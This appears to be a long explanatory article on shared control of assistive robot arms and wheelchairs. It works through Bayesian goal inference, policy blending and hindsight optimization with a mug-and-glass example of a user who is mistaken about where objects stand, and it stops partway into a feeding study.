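# Shared Control of Assistive Robots When the User Is Mistaken About the World

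## What shared autonomy is and how a user's command can be mistaken

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and a robot's own decisions jointly control one device, usually a robot arm or a powered wheelchair. The user has limited movement and gives commands through a joystick, a set of switches or a straw that senses breath, while software estimates what the user is trying to do and adds motion of its own. This works well when the commands reflect what the user wants. It can cause problems when a command is based on a mistake, as when someone reaches for a mug that a carer has moved or drives towards a step they have not seen.

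*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review of the field by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term "shared control" to the early 1970s, when engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were working on robots for space. The term "shared autonomy" followed nearly twenty years later. Some surveys reserve the newer term for systems that adjust their own level of assistance, but usage is loose, and the review treats the two as synonyms. Assistive robots are the most common application, with 49 of the 195 papers the review sampled from 2020 to 2024. User studies tend to be small, with a median of 10 participants among those that had more than two.

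### Who uses these devices, and why an arm is hard to drive

People who get a robot arm have usually lost most of the use of their own arms. In *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm* (2024), Spittel, Meyer and colleagues followed 85 patients in Germany with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the limbs. All were candidates for the JACO, an arm that attaches to a wheelchair, and 72 had severe loss of arm function. Only 32 received the arm during the study. Of the 14 who later reported on living with it, ten used it daily, and the most common uses were handling objects and serving drinks. All 14 felt safe with it, but they are a favourable sample because they had been approved for the arm and had kept it for at least three months.

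Other users have muscular dystrophy, spinal muscular atrophy, cerebral palsy or a spinal cord injury, according to Fortin-Bédard, Atigossou and colleagues (2025) in *The use of robotic arms for individuals with severe upper-limb disabilities*. They cite two earlier studies in which eating and drinking were the main uses, and an economic model's estimate that an arm could cut caregiving time by 41%. But few people own such an arm. Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living*, count three models on the market and list high cost and complex controls among the obstacles.

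Powered wheelchairs are far more common, but not everyone who wants one can drive it. *How many people would benefit from a smart wheelchair?* (Simpson, LoPresti and Cooper, 2008) cites a survey of 65 American clinicians, who had to turn down 10 to 40% of the clients who wanted a powered chair because sensory, motor or cognitive impairments made driving unsafe. Some of these impairments also limit what a driver knows about their surroundings. Weak neck muscles in ALS can keep a person from seeing obstacles beside or behind the chair, and a stroke can leave someone unaware of one side of the scene in front of them. A person who cannot turn or lean to look is also slow to notice when something around them has changed.

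Robot arms are hard to control partly because they can move in more ways than a joystick can command at once. Placing the hand in space takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, which engineers call degrees of freedom. Opening and closing the gripper adds a seventh. The user normally steers the hand, and software works out how to move the arm's six or seven joints. A standard wheelchair joystick has only two axes, so the user controls a few degrees of freedom at a time, in groups called control modes, and presses a button to switch between them. This method is called modal control. In *Shared Control in Modal Teleoperation*, Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa calculate that a two-axis joystick needs at least four modes. In their example, one mode moves the hand in two directions, another moves it in the third direction and controls its roll, another controls pitch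 and yaw, and the last controls the gripper. Fetching a drink can mean going through all four several times, because each small adjustment may need a different mode.

In *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa measured how much time people spend changing modes. Six able-bodied people used a three-axis joystick, which needs only three modes, to dial a telephone, pour water and unscrew a jar. They spent 17.4% of the time changing modes while the arm stood still. They were no quicker at changing modes after about half an hour and an average of more than a hundred changes each. The sample was small, but the three daily JACO users whom the same researchers interviewed also complained about changing modes, despite much longer practice. They often gave up on tasks such as eating and turned to their carers.

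### What the software adds

Many users do not want to hand the whole job to the robot, even though that would do away with the modes. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes home visits to disabled people, who were wary of the failures of fully autonomous robots and keen to stay in control, though most could operate only one or two degrees of freedom. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) cites evidence that people with motor impairments experience an autonomous robot as one more outside agent to depend on. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) cites a study in which wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries also preferred to keep as much control as possible.

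Shared autonomy is a compromise between control by the user and control by the robot. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) divides it into perception, prediction and arbitration. Perception finds the objects the user might want. Prediction, or goal inference, uses the user's commands to estimate which object the user is trying to reach. Arbitration is the rule that sets how much weight the user's command and the robot's own action each get. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes this as "who controls what and when".

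The rule can take several forms. The person and the robot may trade control at set points in a task, or the person may position the hand while the robot controls its angle and grip. The software may also mix the two commands continuously, usually giving the robot more weight as its confidence in the predicted goal rises. Simpson and colleagues describe a similar range in wheelchairs, from some that only prevent collisions and leave the route to the driver to others that take a destination and drive there. When the rule depends on a predicted goal, a misread command does more harm than it would with a plain joystick, because the robot adds its own motion toward the wrong goal.

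### One command, five possible causes

For example, suppose a user wants her mug, which she last saw on the left of a kitchen table. A carer has since swapped it with a glass that was on the right. A kettle blocks the user's view of both, but the robot's camera can see them clearly. The user pushes the joystick left, toward the glass.

Her command looks wrong to anyone who can see the table and knows what she wants. She carried out her plan correctly, but she mistakenly believes that the things on the table are still where they used to be.

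A user can also know where things are on the table but be mistaken about device dynamics, meaning how a given command changes the device's position and speed. For example, she may know that the mug is on the right but think that pushing the stick left will move the hand right. Modal control can easily lead to this kind of mistake, since the same push slides the hand in one mode and turns the wrist in another. The daily JACO users found it hard to remember which mode the arm was in, and employees of its maker, Kinova, told Herlant and colleagues that forgetting could be "a real nightmare".

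A user may also make a slip, pressing the wrong thing even though she knows everything she needs to know. On the joystick in the mode-switching study, pressing two buttons together selected the gripper, and a user who let go of one a moment late ended up in a different mode. If she doesn't notice the slip, she falsely believes the arm is still in the mode it has left.

Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, studied slips on the sip-and-puff straw, where users both move the device and change its mode with hard and soft sips and puffs. Tiredness, stress or saliva in the straw can turn a soft puff into a hard one. The researchers' model divides a command into three steps. The user chooses an action based on their goals and beliefs, then chooses a sip or puff based on their knowledge of the controls, and the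 body and the interface turn that intended input into the one the machine registers. A mistaken belief about the table enters at the first step, a wrong idea of the controls at the second, and a slip at the third. Each step has its own probability distribution, and the researchers fitted the distributions for the last two steps to each user from practice trials.

They then had ten people steer a simulated robot along set paths. When the software was confident that an input was a slip, it either blocked the input or replaced it with the one it judged the user had meant. Replacing worked best. People finished sooner, ended closer to the target, reported less effort and strongly preferred it. Blocking was slower than no help, because someone who kept repeating the same wrong input got no movement. The result is encouraging for slips, but the task made them easy to recognise. The software had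 the correct path and the best sequence of mode changes, so it could count any departure as unintended. It would also have treated a deliberate departure based on a false belief as a slip, and corrected it in the same way.

The user may instead be entirely right. She may have changed her mind and want the sugar bowl at the left edge of the table, which is not on the robot's list of goals. The paper on modal teleoperation mentions waving to a friend, a goal that would not be on any list of objects. Belsare and colleagues had 18 people reach for an object that was not on their comparison system's list and stood behind two that were. The system kept steering the arm towards those two, and people did significantly better with no assistance.

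The last possibility is an error in the robot's own world model, its stored account of where things are and what state they are in. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a robot that takes a closed appliance to be open and one that fails to register a green mug in front of it. In the kitchen, the carer might have swapped the mug and glass back after the camera last recorded them. The user would then be right to push left, but the robot would have the same data as in the original story, a world model with the mug on the right and a user pushing left. The robot could not tell from the command alone whether its world model or the user's belief was out of date.

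### What Bayes' rule makes of the push to the left

Many systems carry out goal inference with Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, describe the usual procedure. The robot holds a probability for each possible goal. When a command arrives, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a user with that goal would have given that command, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

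P(goal | command) ∝ P(command | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, the probability before the command. The term before it is the user model, which describes how people with a given goal behave.

Say that the user generally prefers her mug, so that the priors are 0.7 for the mug and 0.3 for the glass. Say also that people push towards the object they want with probability 0.9 and the other way with probability 0.1. If the robot assumes that the user sees the table as it really is, the sum comes out like this:

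| Possible goal | True position | Prior | Chance of "left" | Product | Probability after the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Glass | left | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.79 |

The glass's probability is now 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The robot therefore helps her towards the wrong object, although it started with the right guess and has an accurate picture of the table.

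More evidence makes the robot's error worse. If she pushes left again and the robot treats the push as independent evidence, the probability of the glass rises to 0.97. Raising the steering accuracy assumed in the user model from 0.9 to 0.99 brings that probability to 0.98 after a single push. A stronger prior for the mug would help, but even with accuracy at 0.9, it would have to exceed 0.9 for the mug to remain more probable after one push.

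The problem lies in the user model. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, a command is more probable the closer it brings the hand to the goal, with a small penalty for effort. The model measures distance to where the robot has located the goal and does not represent where the user thinks the goal is. This is harmless when the goal is on an open table that both the user and the robot can see, as in many experiments, but much less so when the goal is behind a kettle.

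Probabilities of this size are high enough for a robot to act on. Liu and colleagues set their robot to start taking a larger share of control when its confidence passes 0.6 and the hand is near enough to the goal. Herlant and colleagues warn, in their paper on modal teleoperation, that a user may be unable to overpower a robot that is confident and wrong. The user in the kitchen would not try to overpower it at first. People usually notice that a robot has misread them when the arm veers away from where they want it to go, but this arm is going left, as she asked, so she has no reason to object until the glass comes into view.

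Suppose instead that the robot assumes she still pictures the old table, with the mug on the left. A push to the left then has probability 0.9 if she wants the mug and 0.1 if she wants the glass. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.63 for the mug and 0.03 for the glass, so the probability that she wants the mug is about 0.95. The priors, the command and the rule are unchanged, so the different assumption about what she believes is enough to reverse the answer.

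A command is thus evidence of both what the user wants and what she believes. A push to the left could come from a woman who wants the glass and knows where it is, or from one who wants the mug and doesn't know about the swap. To tell these cases apart, a robot would have to estimate goals and beliefs together, using clues such as whether the kettle is in her line of sight. Even if it correctly concluded that she wanted the mug, it would still have to choose between going left as she commanded, going right against her push, and telling her that the mug has moved.

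## Policy blending: the HERB grasping study

When the user's command and the robot's own plan disagree, the simplest compromise is to average them. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, set out this method under the name policy blending. It remains common: Hagenow and colleagues found some form of input blending in 32 of their 195 papers. At each moment the robot executes

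robot's action = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the user's input, and P is the action the robot would take on its own to reach its predicted goal. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of the blended command. With α = 0 the arm does exactly what the user commands, and with α = 1 it executes only P. The arbitration function recalculates α as the situation changes. α can depend on the distance to the goal, the nearest obstacle or a user-operated switch.

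Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* that many older methods are particular choices of P and α. In a takeover scheme, α stays at 0 until a trigger, such as the hand coming close to an object, then jumps to 1 and the robot finishes the grasp. Virtual fixtures guide the user along a preset path, so P is motion along the path and α sets how firmly the robot holds her to it. In one such system, α rose with the probability of the predicted intention, but only up to a limit, so the robot never took over completely. Potential fields are imaginary forces that pull the arm towards a goal and push it away from obstacles, and P is the motion those forces would produce. The formula also covers methods that divide control by type of motion. If the user pushes a cylinder into a socket while the robot keeps it at the right angle, α is 1 for the angle and 0 for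 everything else.

### Predicting the goal from the path

The robot needs a goal before it can work out P. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, infer one from the path the user has taken so far. For each possible goal G, they add the cost of that path to the cost of the best remaining path to G, then compare the total with the cost of the best direct path from the start:

score(G) = prior(G) × exp(cost of best direct path − cost of path so far − cost of best remaining path)

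If the user's path so far would be a long detour for someone who wants G, the exponent is a large negative number and G scores badly. If she is still on an efficient route to G, the exponent is close to zero and G's score depends mainly on its prior. The robot picks the goal with the highest score. A simple sum of squared velocities along the path worked well as the cost in practice.

In the kitchen example with the mug and glass, we can use path length as the cost to keep the numbers simple. Suppose that each object is 4 units from where the hand started and that the hand has moved 2 units straight towards the glass. The glass is now 2 units away, for a total of 4, so there is no detour and the exponential is 1. The mug is still 4 units away, for a total of 6, so the detour is 2 and the exponential is about 0.14. Multiplying by the earlier priors of 0.7 for the mug and 0.3 for the glass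 gives scores of 0.09 and 0.30, so the probability of the glass is about 0.76.

Like the user model in the earlier calculation, this predictor assumes that the user knows where everything is. The formula then blends her input with a plan for only the most likely goal, whereas hindsight optimization considers every goal.

Users can learn to make their goals easier to predict. Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee (2013), in *Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces*, trained four people to exaggerate their movements to one side or the other. On a scale from −1 (confidently wrong) to 1 (confidently right), the average prediction score rose from 0.19 to 0.27. With four new people and a simulated robot built to human proportions, it rose from 0.21 to 0.42. But this helps only users who are heading for the right place, because exaggerating a mistaken reach towards the glass will make the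 robot more confident in the wrong goal.

### Eight students and a robot that was sometimes wrong

Dragan and Srinivasa ran the user study to find out how large α should be. They used HERB, a robot with two seven-jointed arms on a wheeled base. A camera system tracked the participant's body, and the pose of their arm served as U in place of joystick input. The eight participants, four men and four women, were students familiar with robots or video games but new to this system.

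Each trial had two objects on a table, and the participant had to grasp the farther one. Some targets were easy to reach and others were at the limit of what the interface allowed. In the "right" condition, the researchers told the robot which object was the target. In the "wrong" condition, the robot used a cruder predictor than the one above, which chose the nearest object as the target. The robot pursued the wrong object until the participant's input came closer to the correct one.

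The robot's confidence in its prediction depended only on distance:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance from the user's arm pose to the predicted target, and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. When d is half of D, confidence is 0.5. In the timid mode, α rose with c but levelled off below 1, so the user always kept some control. In the aggressive mode, the robot took control as soon as c passed a threshold.

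In this within-subjects study, each participant practised without assistance, then did all four kinds of task (easy or hard, with the robot right or wrong) once in each mode. The researchers balanced the order so that practice would not favour one condition.

Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and tasks took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot was wrong than when it was right. The aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid mode overall, but the effect of the mode depended on whether the robot was right. When the robot was wrong, the timid mode was significantly faster. When it was right, the two modes were about equal on easy tasks, and the aggressive mode was faster for every participant on hard tasks. The three-way interaction among difficulty, mode and correctness was not significant (p = 0.11).

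The overall average also depends on how often the robot was wrong, which the researchers set at half the time. Dragan and colleagues estimate that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. That estimate is rough at best, because it comes from eight people who did each combination once.

Participants mostly preferred the faster mode. Everyone favoured the aggressive mode on hard tasks when the robot predicted correctly, and participants clearly preferred the timid mode when it predicted wrongly. On easy tasks with a correct prediction, they split evenly. Some chose the timid mode, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control, which may help explain why users with spinal cord injuries in an earlier study had preferred manual control. Other participants followed the robot's motion in the aggressive mode without realising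 they had lost control, because the robot was going where they wanted.

Participants said that they no longer trusted the aggressive mode once they had seen the robot make a mistake, and that they could not tell from its motion whether it was right. These were comments, not measurements, but they suggest that one bad prediction can make people doubt later good ones, an effect that completion times do not measure.

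In every trial, the participants knew which object they had to grasp and could see where it was, so only the robot could be wrong. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot should hold back when its prediction may be false, but it did not test what happens when the user is wrong and the robot is right.

### Blending at the kitchen table

While the user in the kitchen still believes that the mug is on the left, her command U and the robot's proposal P both point left. Because U and P are the same, changing α doesn't change their average, and the arm moves in the wrong direction at full speed.

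When the glass comes into view, she realises her mistake and pushes right at +1, while the robot still commands −1, towards the glass. With α = 0.4, the arm moves at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2, which is the direction she wants at a fifth of the speed she asked for. With α = 0.5, it stops. With α = 0.8, it moves at 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 and continues towards the glass despite her push.

The last row of the table shows the opposite case, where the robot has correctly worked out that she wants the mug, but she is still pushing left by mistake.

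| Situation | User's command | Robot's proposal | Motion at α = 0.4 | Motion at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is mistaken, and the robot predicts the glass | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| She has seen her mistake, but the robot still predicts the glass | +1 | −1 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| She is mistaken, but the robot predicts the mug | −1 | +1 | −0.2 | +0.6 |

A high α is harmful in the second row and useful in the third, so no single setting suits both. Basing α on the robot's confidence doesn't solve this, because confidence reflects how sure the robot is of its prediction, not whether the user's beliefs are true. In the second row, the robot may be very sure because it has watched her move most of the way to the glass.

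A joystick could make this worse than it was on HERB. On HERB, the distance d was measured from the user's own arm pose, so she could lower the robot's confidence by moving her arm away from the wrong object. A joystick gives no arm pose, so a similar rule would probably measure from the robot's hand. The robot could then raise its own confidence by moving towards that object.

In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that α should depend on the robot's confidence in the user as well as in itself. They use confidence in the user to mean how good she is at carrying out the task. A skilled driver who wrongly believes the mug is on the left would therefore get more control and reach the glass sooner.

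### When the average of two safe actions is unsafe

The roboticist Pete Trautman objects to the averaging itself. Suppose a wheelchair is heading straight for a post, and the driver steers left to avoid it while the robot steers right by the same amount. Either course is safe, but with α = 0.5 the two cancel out and the chair hits the post. Neither the driver nor the robot has made a mistake, and better goal prediction would not help, since both may be heading for the same doorway.

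His alternative, probabilistic shared control, chooses among safe motions instead of averaging. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues (2017) built a practical version for wheelchairs in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*. The planner lists the velocities that avoid a collision and scores each for heading, clearance and speed. The software picks the one that best balances a high score against closeness to what the driver seems to want. The list excludes driving straight at the post, so a driver who steers left will normally get a left turn. The chosen motion is only as safe as the planner's list, which still depends on an accurate map.

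One reply is that a sensible arbitration rule avoids most of the danger of averaging the user's and planner's commands. Ezeh and colleagues compared their probabilistic method with a form of linear blending in which the planner's weight, α, rises towards 1 as clearance shrinks. The planner therefore has almost full control near an obstacle, and very little averaging takes place. Ten able-bodied people drove a simulated wheelchair through a course with tight corridors and a narrow doorway. With a sip-and-puff switch, they averaged 29.0 collisions without help, 9.4 with linear blending and 5.4 with the probabilistic method. With switches in a headrest, the averages were 8.6, 1.3 and 2.2. Both methods cut collisions significantly, and neither was clearly better overall. With an ordinary joystick, neither significantly improved driving.

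A companion study, *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017), found the probabilistic method safer, particularly for novices. Another possible remedy is to learn when to blend. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement* (2021) does this and reports better grasping than under direct control, though with simulated users. Trautman is right that averaging does not guarantee safety, but how often this matters depends on the value of α near obstacles.

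Neither method in the wheelchair experiment would have corrected a driver who was mistaken about where to go. The planner's goal was a point one metre away in the direction of her command, so it would have steered her around the furniture but still towards the wrong room.

### Blending with pretrained models

HERB's predictor needed a list of objects the user might want. Recent systems can do without the list by taking P from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot motion. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, apply the 2012 formula directly to the output of such a model, without retraining it. When the user gives no input, α is 1 and the model drives. When she does, one of three rules sets α. Takeover drops it to 0, equal blending sets it at 0.5, and the third rule uses the cosine of the angle θ between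 the two commands:

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos θ))

α is about 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and about 0.002 when they point in opposite directions.

Fourteen able-bodied people tried the rules in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup.

| Method | α when the commands are opposite | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
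|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | no user command | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| User alone | no model | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Takeover | 0 | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| Equal blending | 0.5 | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Cosine rule | about 0.002 | 75.0% | 67.2% |

On the real arm, all three rules beat unaided control, and people had to give commands for less than half the time. In simulation, equal blending was no better than unaided control. Zhou and colleagues link its high workload in simulation to a task on which people had to keep pushing directly against the model. This is the same standstill at α = 0.5 as in the kitchen example.

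The cosine rule would handle the case in the second row of the kitchen table, because the arm would go right at almost full speed as soon as the user pushed right. But it would fail in the third row, where the robot has the mug's location right and the user doesn't, because it yields to the user whenever her input opposes the robot's. Takeover would do the same. Both rules assume that the user is right in a conflict. That is reasonable with a model that succeeds 8.3% of the time by itself, but will be less so with a more reliable one.

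A man with quadriplegia also tested the system at home. He was very experienced with robot arms. With assistance on the real arm, he succeeded as often as without it and finished 15.5% sooner. He still ranked unaided control first and reported a higher workload with every form of assistance on that arm. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that blending can fail when the model is confidently wrong. They also mention Trautman's problem, in which the model steers left around an obstacle while the user steers right. They reply that in practice the user can push straight back against the model and reverse out.

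*BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses blending to train a robot. A person watches the robot work and steps in when it goes wrong, and the robot later learns from the blended motion. The robot's model takes no verbal instructions. It is a diffusion policy, which generates motion by refining random noise. α depends on how closely the person's and the robot's commands agree, how familiar the scene is from the training data and how hard the person pushes. With full agreement and full confidence, a push at a tenth of the maximum leaves α at about 0.96, while a full push brings it close to zero within a few steps. Force is a reasonable sign of conviction, but a person with a false belief can push as hard as one who is right.

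After five rounds of corrections by expert demonstrators using blending, the robot put a can away in a cupboard on 70% of attempts, compared with 40% when the demonstrators had taken full control during corrections. At scooping almonds, it succeeded on 50% of attempts, compared with 15%. Fourteen novices also finished the tasks faster with blending, but the study found no clear difference in workload. A mistaken command matters more during training, because a correction based on a false belief could affect the robot's behaviour long after the person has noticed the error.

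Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, move away from the weighted average and towards Trautman's approach. They treat the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the motion the user intends, and use Bayes' rule to steer a vision-language-action model while it is still generating its action:

P(action | command) ∝ P(command | action) × P(action)

The last term comes from the model, so the result stays close to motions that are plausible under the model. If the arm could pass an obstacle on either side, a push to the left should favour the left-hand route over a path through the middle. When people used the system to put a grape in a drawer, the arm took significantly shorter paths than with linear blending.

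In a longer tidying task, 17 able-bodied novices completed 91.3% of the steps with Assistron and 96.3% with a plain joystick. The model alone, following spoken commands, completed 13.7%. Assistron took less mental and physical effort than the joystick, but the novices trusted it less.

This model assumes that the user's inputs vary randomly around the action they intend, so it can account for a shaky hand or a coarse joystick but not a false belief. The user in the kitchen intends to go left, so the more accurately the software infers that intention, the more directly the arm moves to the glass.

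## Hindsight optimization: grasping and feeding with a robot arm

Policy blending gives little help until the robot is fairly sure which object the user wants, and on a crowded table that may not happen until the hand has almost reached it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) points out that a robot can often help sooner, because some motions are useful whatever the goal is. If a mug and a glass both stand at the far edge of a table, moving the hand forward helps with either. The method weights every possible goal by its probability and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Kris Hauser's 2013 system also planned for several goals at once, but only with squared distance as the cost. Hindsight optimization works with any cost function for which the robot can compute the cost of finishing the task.

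In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) extended the method and tested it on feeding. They report a failure in which the robot misjudged where the food was and worked against users who were right.

### The goal as a hidden state

The method treats assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the situation. The visible part, x, is the position and angle of the robot's hand. The hidden part, g, is the user's goal, which comes from a fixed list and does not change during the task. At each moment the user gives a command u, the robot observes it and chooses its own action a, and the hand moves by the sum of u and a. The robot also keeps a belief b(g), the probability it currently gives to each goal.

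To learn from commands, the robot needs a user model. Javdani and colleagues use maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, which assumes that people roughly minimise some cost and that a sequence of commands becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. For a single command, their approximation is

P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

V_g(x) is the lowest cost at which the user can reach g from x. Q_g(x, u) is the cost if she gives command u now and does as well as possible afterwards, so Q_g(x, u) − V_g(x) is the cost that u wastes. The exponential is 1 for a command that wastes nothing, 0.37 for one that wastes one unit and 0.14 for one that wastes two. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the kitchen example would mean that a push in the wrong direction costs about 2.2 units more than a push in the right one.

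In the experiments, the cost function assigned the same cost to every moment while the hand was far from its target, and over the last stretch the cost fell steadily to zero. Javdani and colleagues chose this shape because people move quickly when they are far from an object and slow down to line up with it. Where an object can be grasped in several ways (16 in one of their examples), the robot plans for the one with the lowest cost. The calculation is simple enough for the robot to repeat 50 times a second.

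### Evidence from the user alone

The predictor in the HERB study scored each goal by the path the hand had taken so far. This works when the user has made all of the motion, but if the robot has made some of it, the predictor counts the robot's help as evidence of the user's goal.

Suppose the user in the kitchen hasn't touched the joystick yet. The priors are 0.7 for the mug and 0.3 for the glass, so the robot moves 2 of the 4 units towards the mug on its own. With the path-length costs used earlier, reaching the glass would now involve a detour of 2 units, which multiplies the glass's score by 0.14. The probability of the mug rises from 0.70 to about 0.95, although the user has done nothing.

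Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by leaving the robot's motion out of the evidence. They take each command the user gave, work out how probable it was for each goal from wherever the hand was at the time, and multiply the results:

P(g | commands so far) ∝ P(g) × P(u₁ | x₁, g) × P(u₂ | x₂, g) × …

If the user gives no commands, the probabilities stay the same, so the robot isn't misled by its own motion. Her commands can still mislead it, because it treats a push to the left as evidence for whatever is really on the left, even if she is mistaken about what is there.

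### Averaging over the goals

The ideal robot would choose its actions by looking ahead to everything it might learn about the goal and how it would respond. That is not feasible when positions and commands are continuous. Hindsight optimization makes the problem manageable by assuming that the robot will find out the goal immediately after its next action. The expected cost of an action is then a weighted average of its costs for the separate goals:

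Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

Q_g(x, u, a) is the cost of taking action a now, given the user's command u, and then doing what is best for goal g. The robot picks the action with the lowest average cost across goals. This average is optimistic because it is calculated as if the robot will learn the goal at the next step, which it won't. The true expected cost is therefore never lower than the average.

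In the experiments, Javdani and colleagues simplified further by computing each Q_g as if the user were about to let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish. The robot therefore didn't have to predict her later commands. Their cost function had no term for obstacles, so the experiments don't test Trautman's objection to averaging.

Hindsight optimization has no separate rule for setting the robot's share of control, unlike blending, which uses α. If the hand is midway between two equally likely objects, the robot's assistance towards each cancels out, and only the user's input moves the arm. As one object becomes more likely, the assistance towards it grows. If both objects are straight ahead, the robot moves forward at once, even though it can't predict which one the user wants.

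### Why the robot never tests its guess

Because the robot assumes it will learn the user's goal at the next step, it never chooses an action in order to learn from the user's response. Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because the user is constantly giving commands, so the robot gets information without seeking it. A robot that did seek information would move the hand to wherever the commands for different goals differ most. Javdani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers.

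This defence is reasonable when only the goal is in doubt. It is much weaker when the user may not know where things are, because further commands based on the same false belief only make the robot more confident in the wrong goal. In the kitchen, the robot could usefully stop, or move the kettle aside, and see whether she changes direction. A better approximation would not be enough to produce that behaviour. The hidden state contains only her goal, so even a perfect solution of the model could not represent that she doesn't know about the swap.

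Two assumptions rule it out. The first is that "all uncertainty is over the user's goal, and the environment state is known". The second is that "the user selects actions based only on s, the current environment state" together with her goal. The robot therefore assumes that its record of the table is correct and that the user is acting on that same record. The feeding study violated the first assumption, and the mug example violates the second.

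### The push towards the glass

Far from its targets, the robot moves towards each goal in proportion to that goal's probability. Before the user touches the joystick, the robot's net push is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to the right, towards the mug she wants. She then mistakenly pushes left, and the probabilities become 0.79 for the glass and 0.21 for the mug. This single command reverses the robot's net push to about 0.59 to the left (calculated from the unrounded probabilities).

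The robot adds that push to her own. If her command has a strength of 1, the hand moves left at 1.59, while under blending it would have moved at 1. After she pushes left again, the glass has a probability of 0.97 and the robot's push is 0.94, so the hand moves toward the wrong object at 1.94, nearly twice as fast as it would without help.

The robot can also be slow to respond when a user switches goals. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (Aronson and Short, 2024) studies this algorithm from the user's side, treating the robot and its software as a system she has to steer. It shows that the goal probabilities accumulate every command without limit, so she must put in about as much effort towards the new goal as she has already spent on the old one before the robot registers the change.

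Suppose she pushes left ten times before the glass comes into view, then starts pushing right. After eight pushes to the right, the glass still has a probability of 0.97. The robot's push of 0.94 to the left almost cancels hers, and the hand has barely moved. The mug becomes the more likely goal again only with the tenth push to the right.

Aronson and Short suggest making the robot gradually forget old evidence by multiplying its accumulated evidence by a number k between 0 and 1 at each step, before adding the new command. With k = 0.5, the odds in this example could never rise above 81 to 1 in favour of the glass, and a single push to the right would bring them back to about even. They have not tested this with users. A drawback is that the robot would also forget its prior, so her usual preference for the mug, which is the robot's best clue that something is wrong, would fade too.

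### Grasping: faster, but with "a mind of its own"

Javdani and colleagues first compared their method with blending on an easy task. Ten people with robotics experience, nine men and one woman, used a pair of joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They grasped each object once with each method, after practising with both. The researchers told them nothing about how the methods worked.

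People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimization than with blending (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks significantly less (p = 0.021). The advantage was larger on trials that took a long time with blending. But people felt less in control with hindsight optimization (p = 0.007) and leaned towards blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization). They also rated blending higher as a system they would like to use, at 4.9 out of 7 against 4.1. Neither of these last two differences was statistically significant, and the study had only ten participants, but the researchers had expected people to prefer the faster method. One participant agreed that hindsight optimization was quicker but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

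The recorded commands help to explain the split. Some of those who liked the method had learned to let the robot do most of the work. One never pushed along one of the axes, because the robot always moved that way by itself. People who preferred blending often pushed against the assistance. In one such case, the researchers calculated how the robot would have moved if it had known the true goal, and found that the user's commands would sometimes have opposed that motion too. The user was disagreeing with the robot about how to reach the object, not about which object to reach.

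This matters for any robot that treats a user's resistance as a sign of error. A user may push back because the robot has the wrong goal or the wrong position for the right goal, or because she would rather approach from the other side.

### Feeding: help with the hardest part

The second study used a Kinova MICO, a commercial assistive arm, with a two-axis joystick and three control modes. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 and excluded one who had not understood the instructions. A camera on the robot's wrist located three bites of food on a plate. Participants said aloud which bite they wanted, steered the fork above it, then held down a button. The robot lowered the fork, speared whatever was beneath it and served the food.

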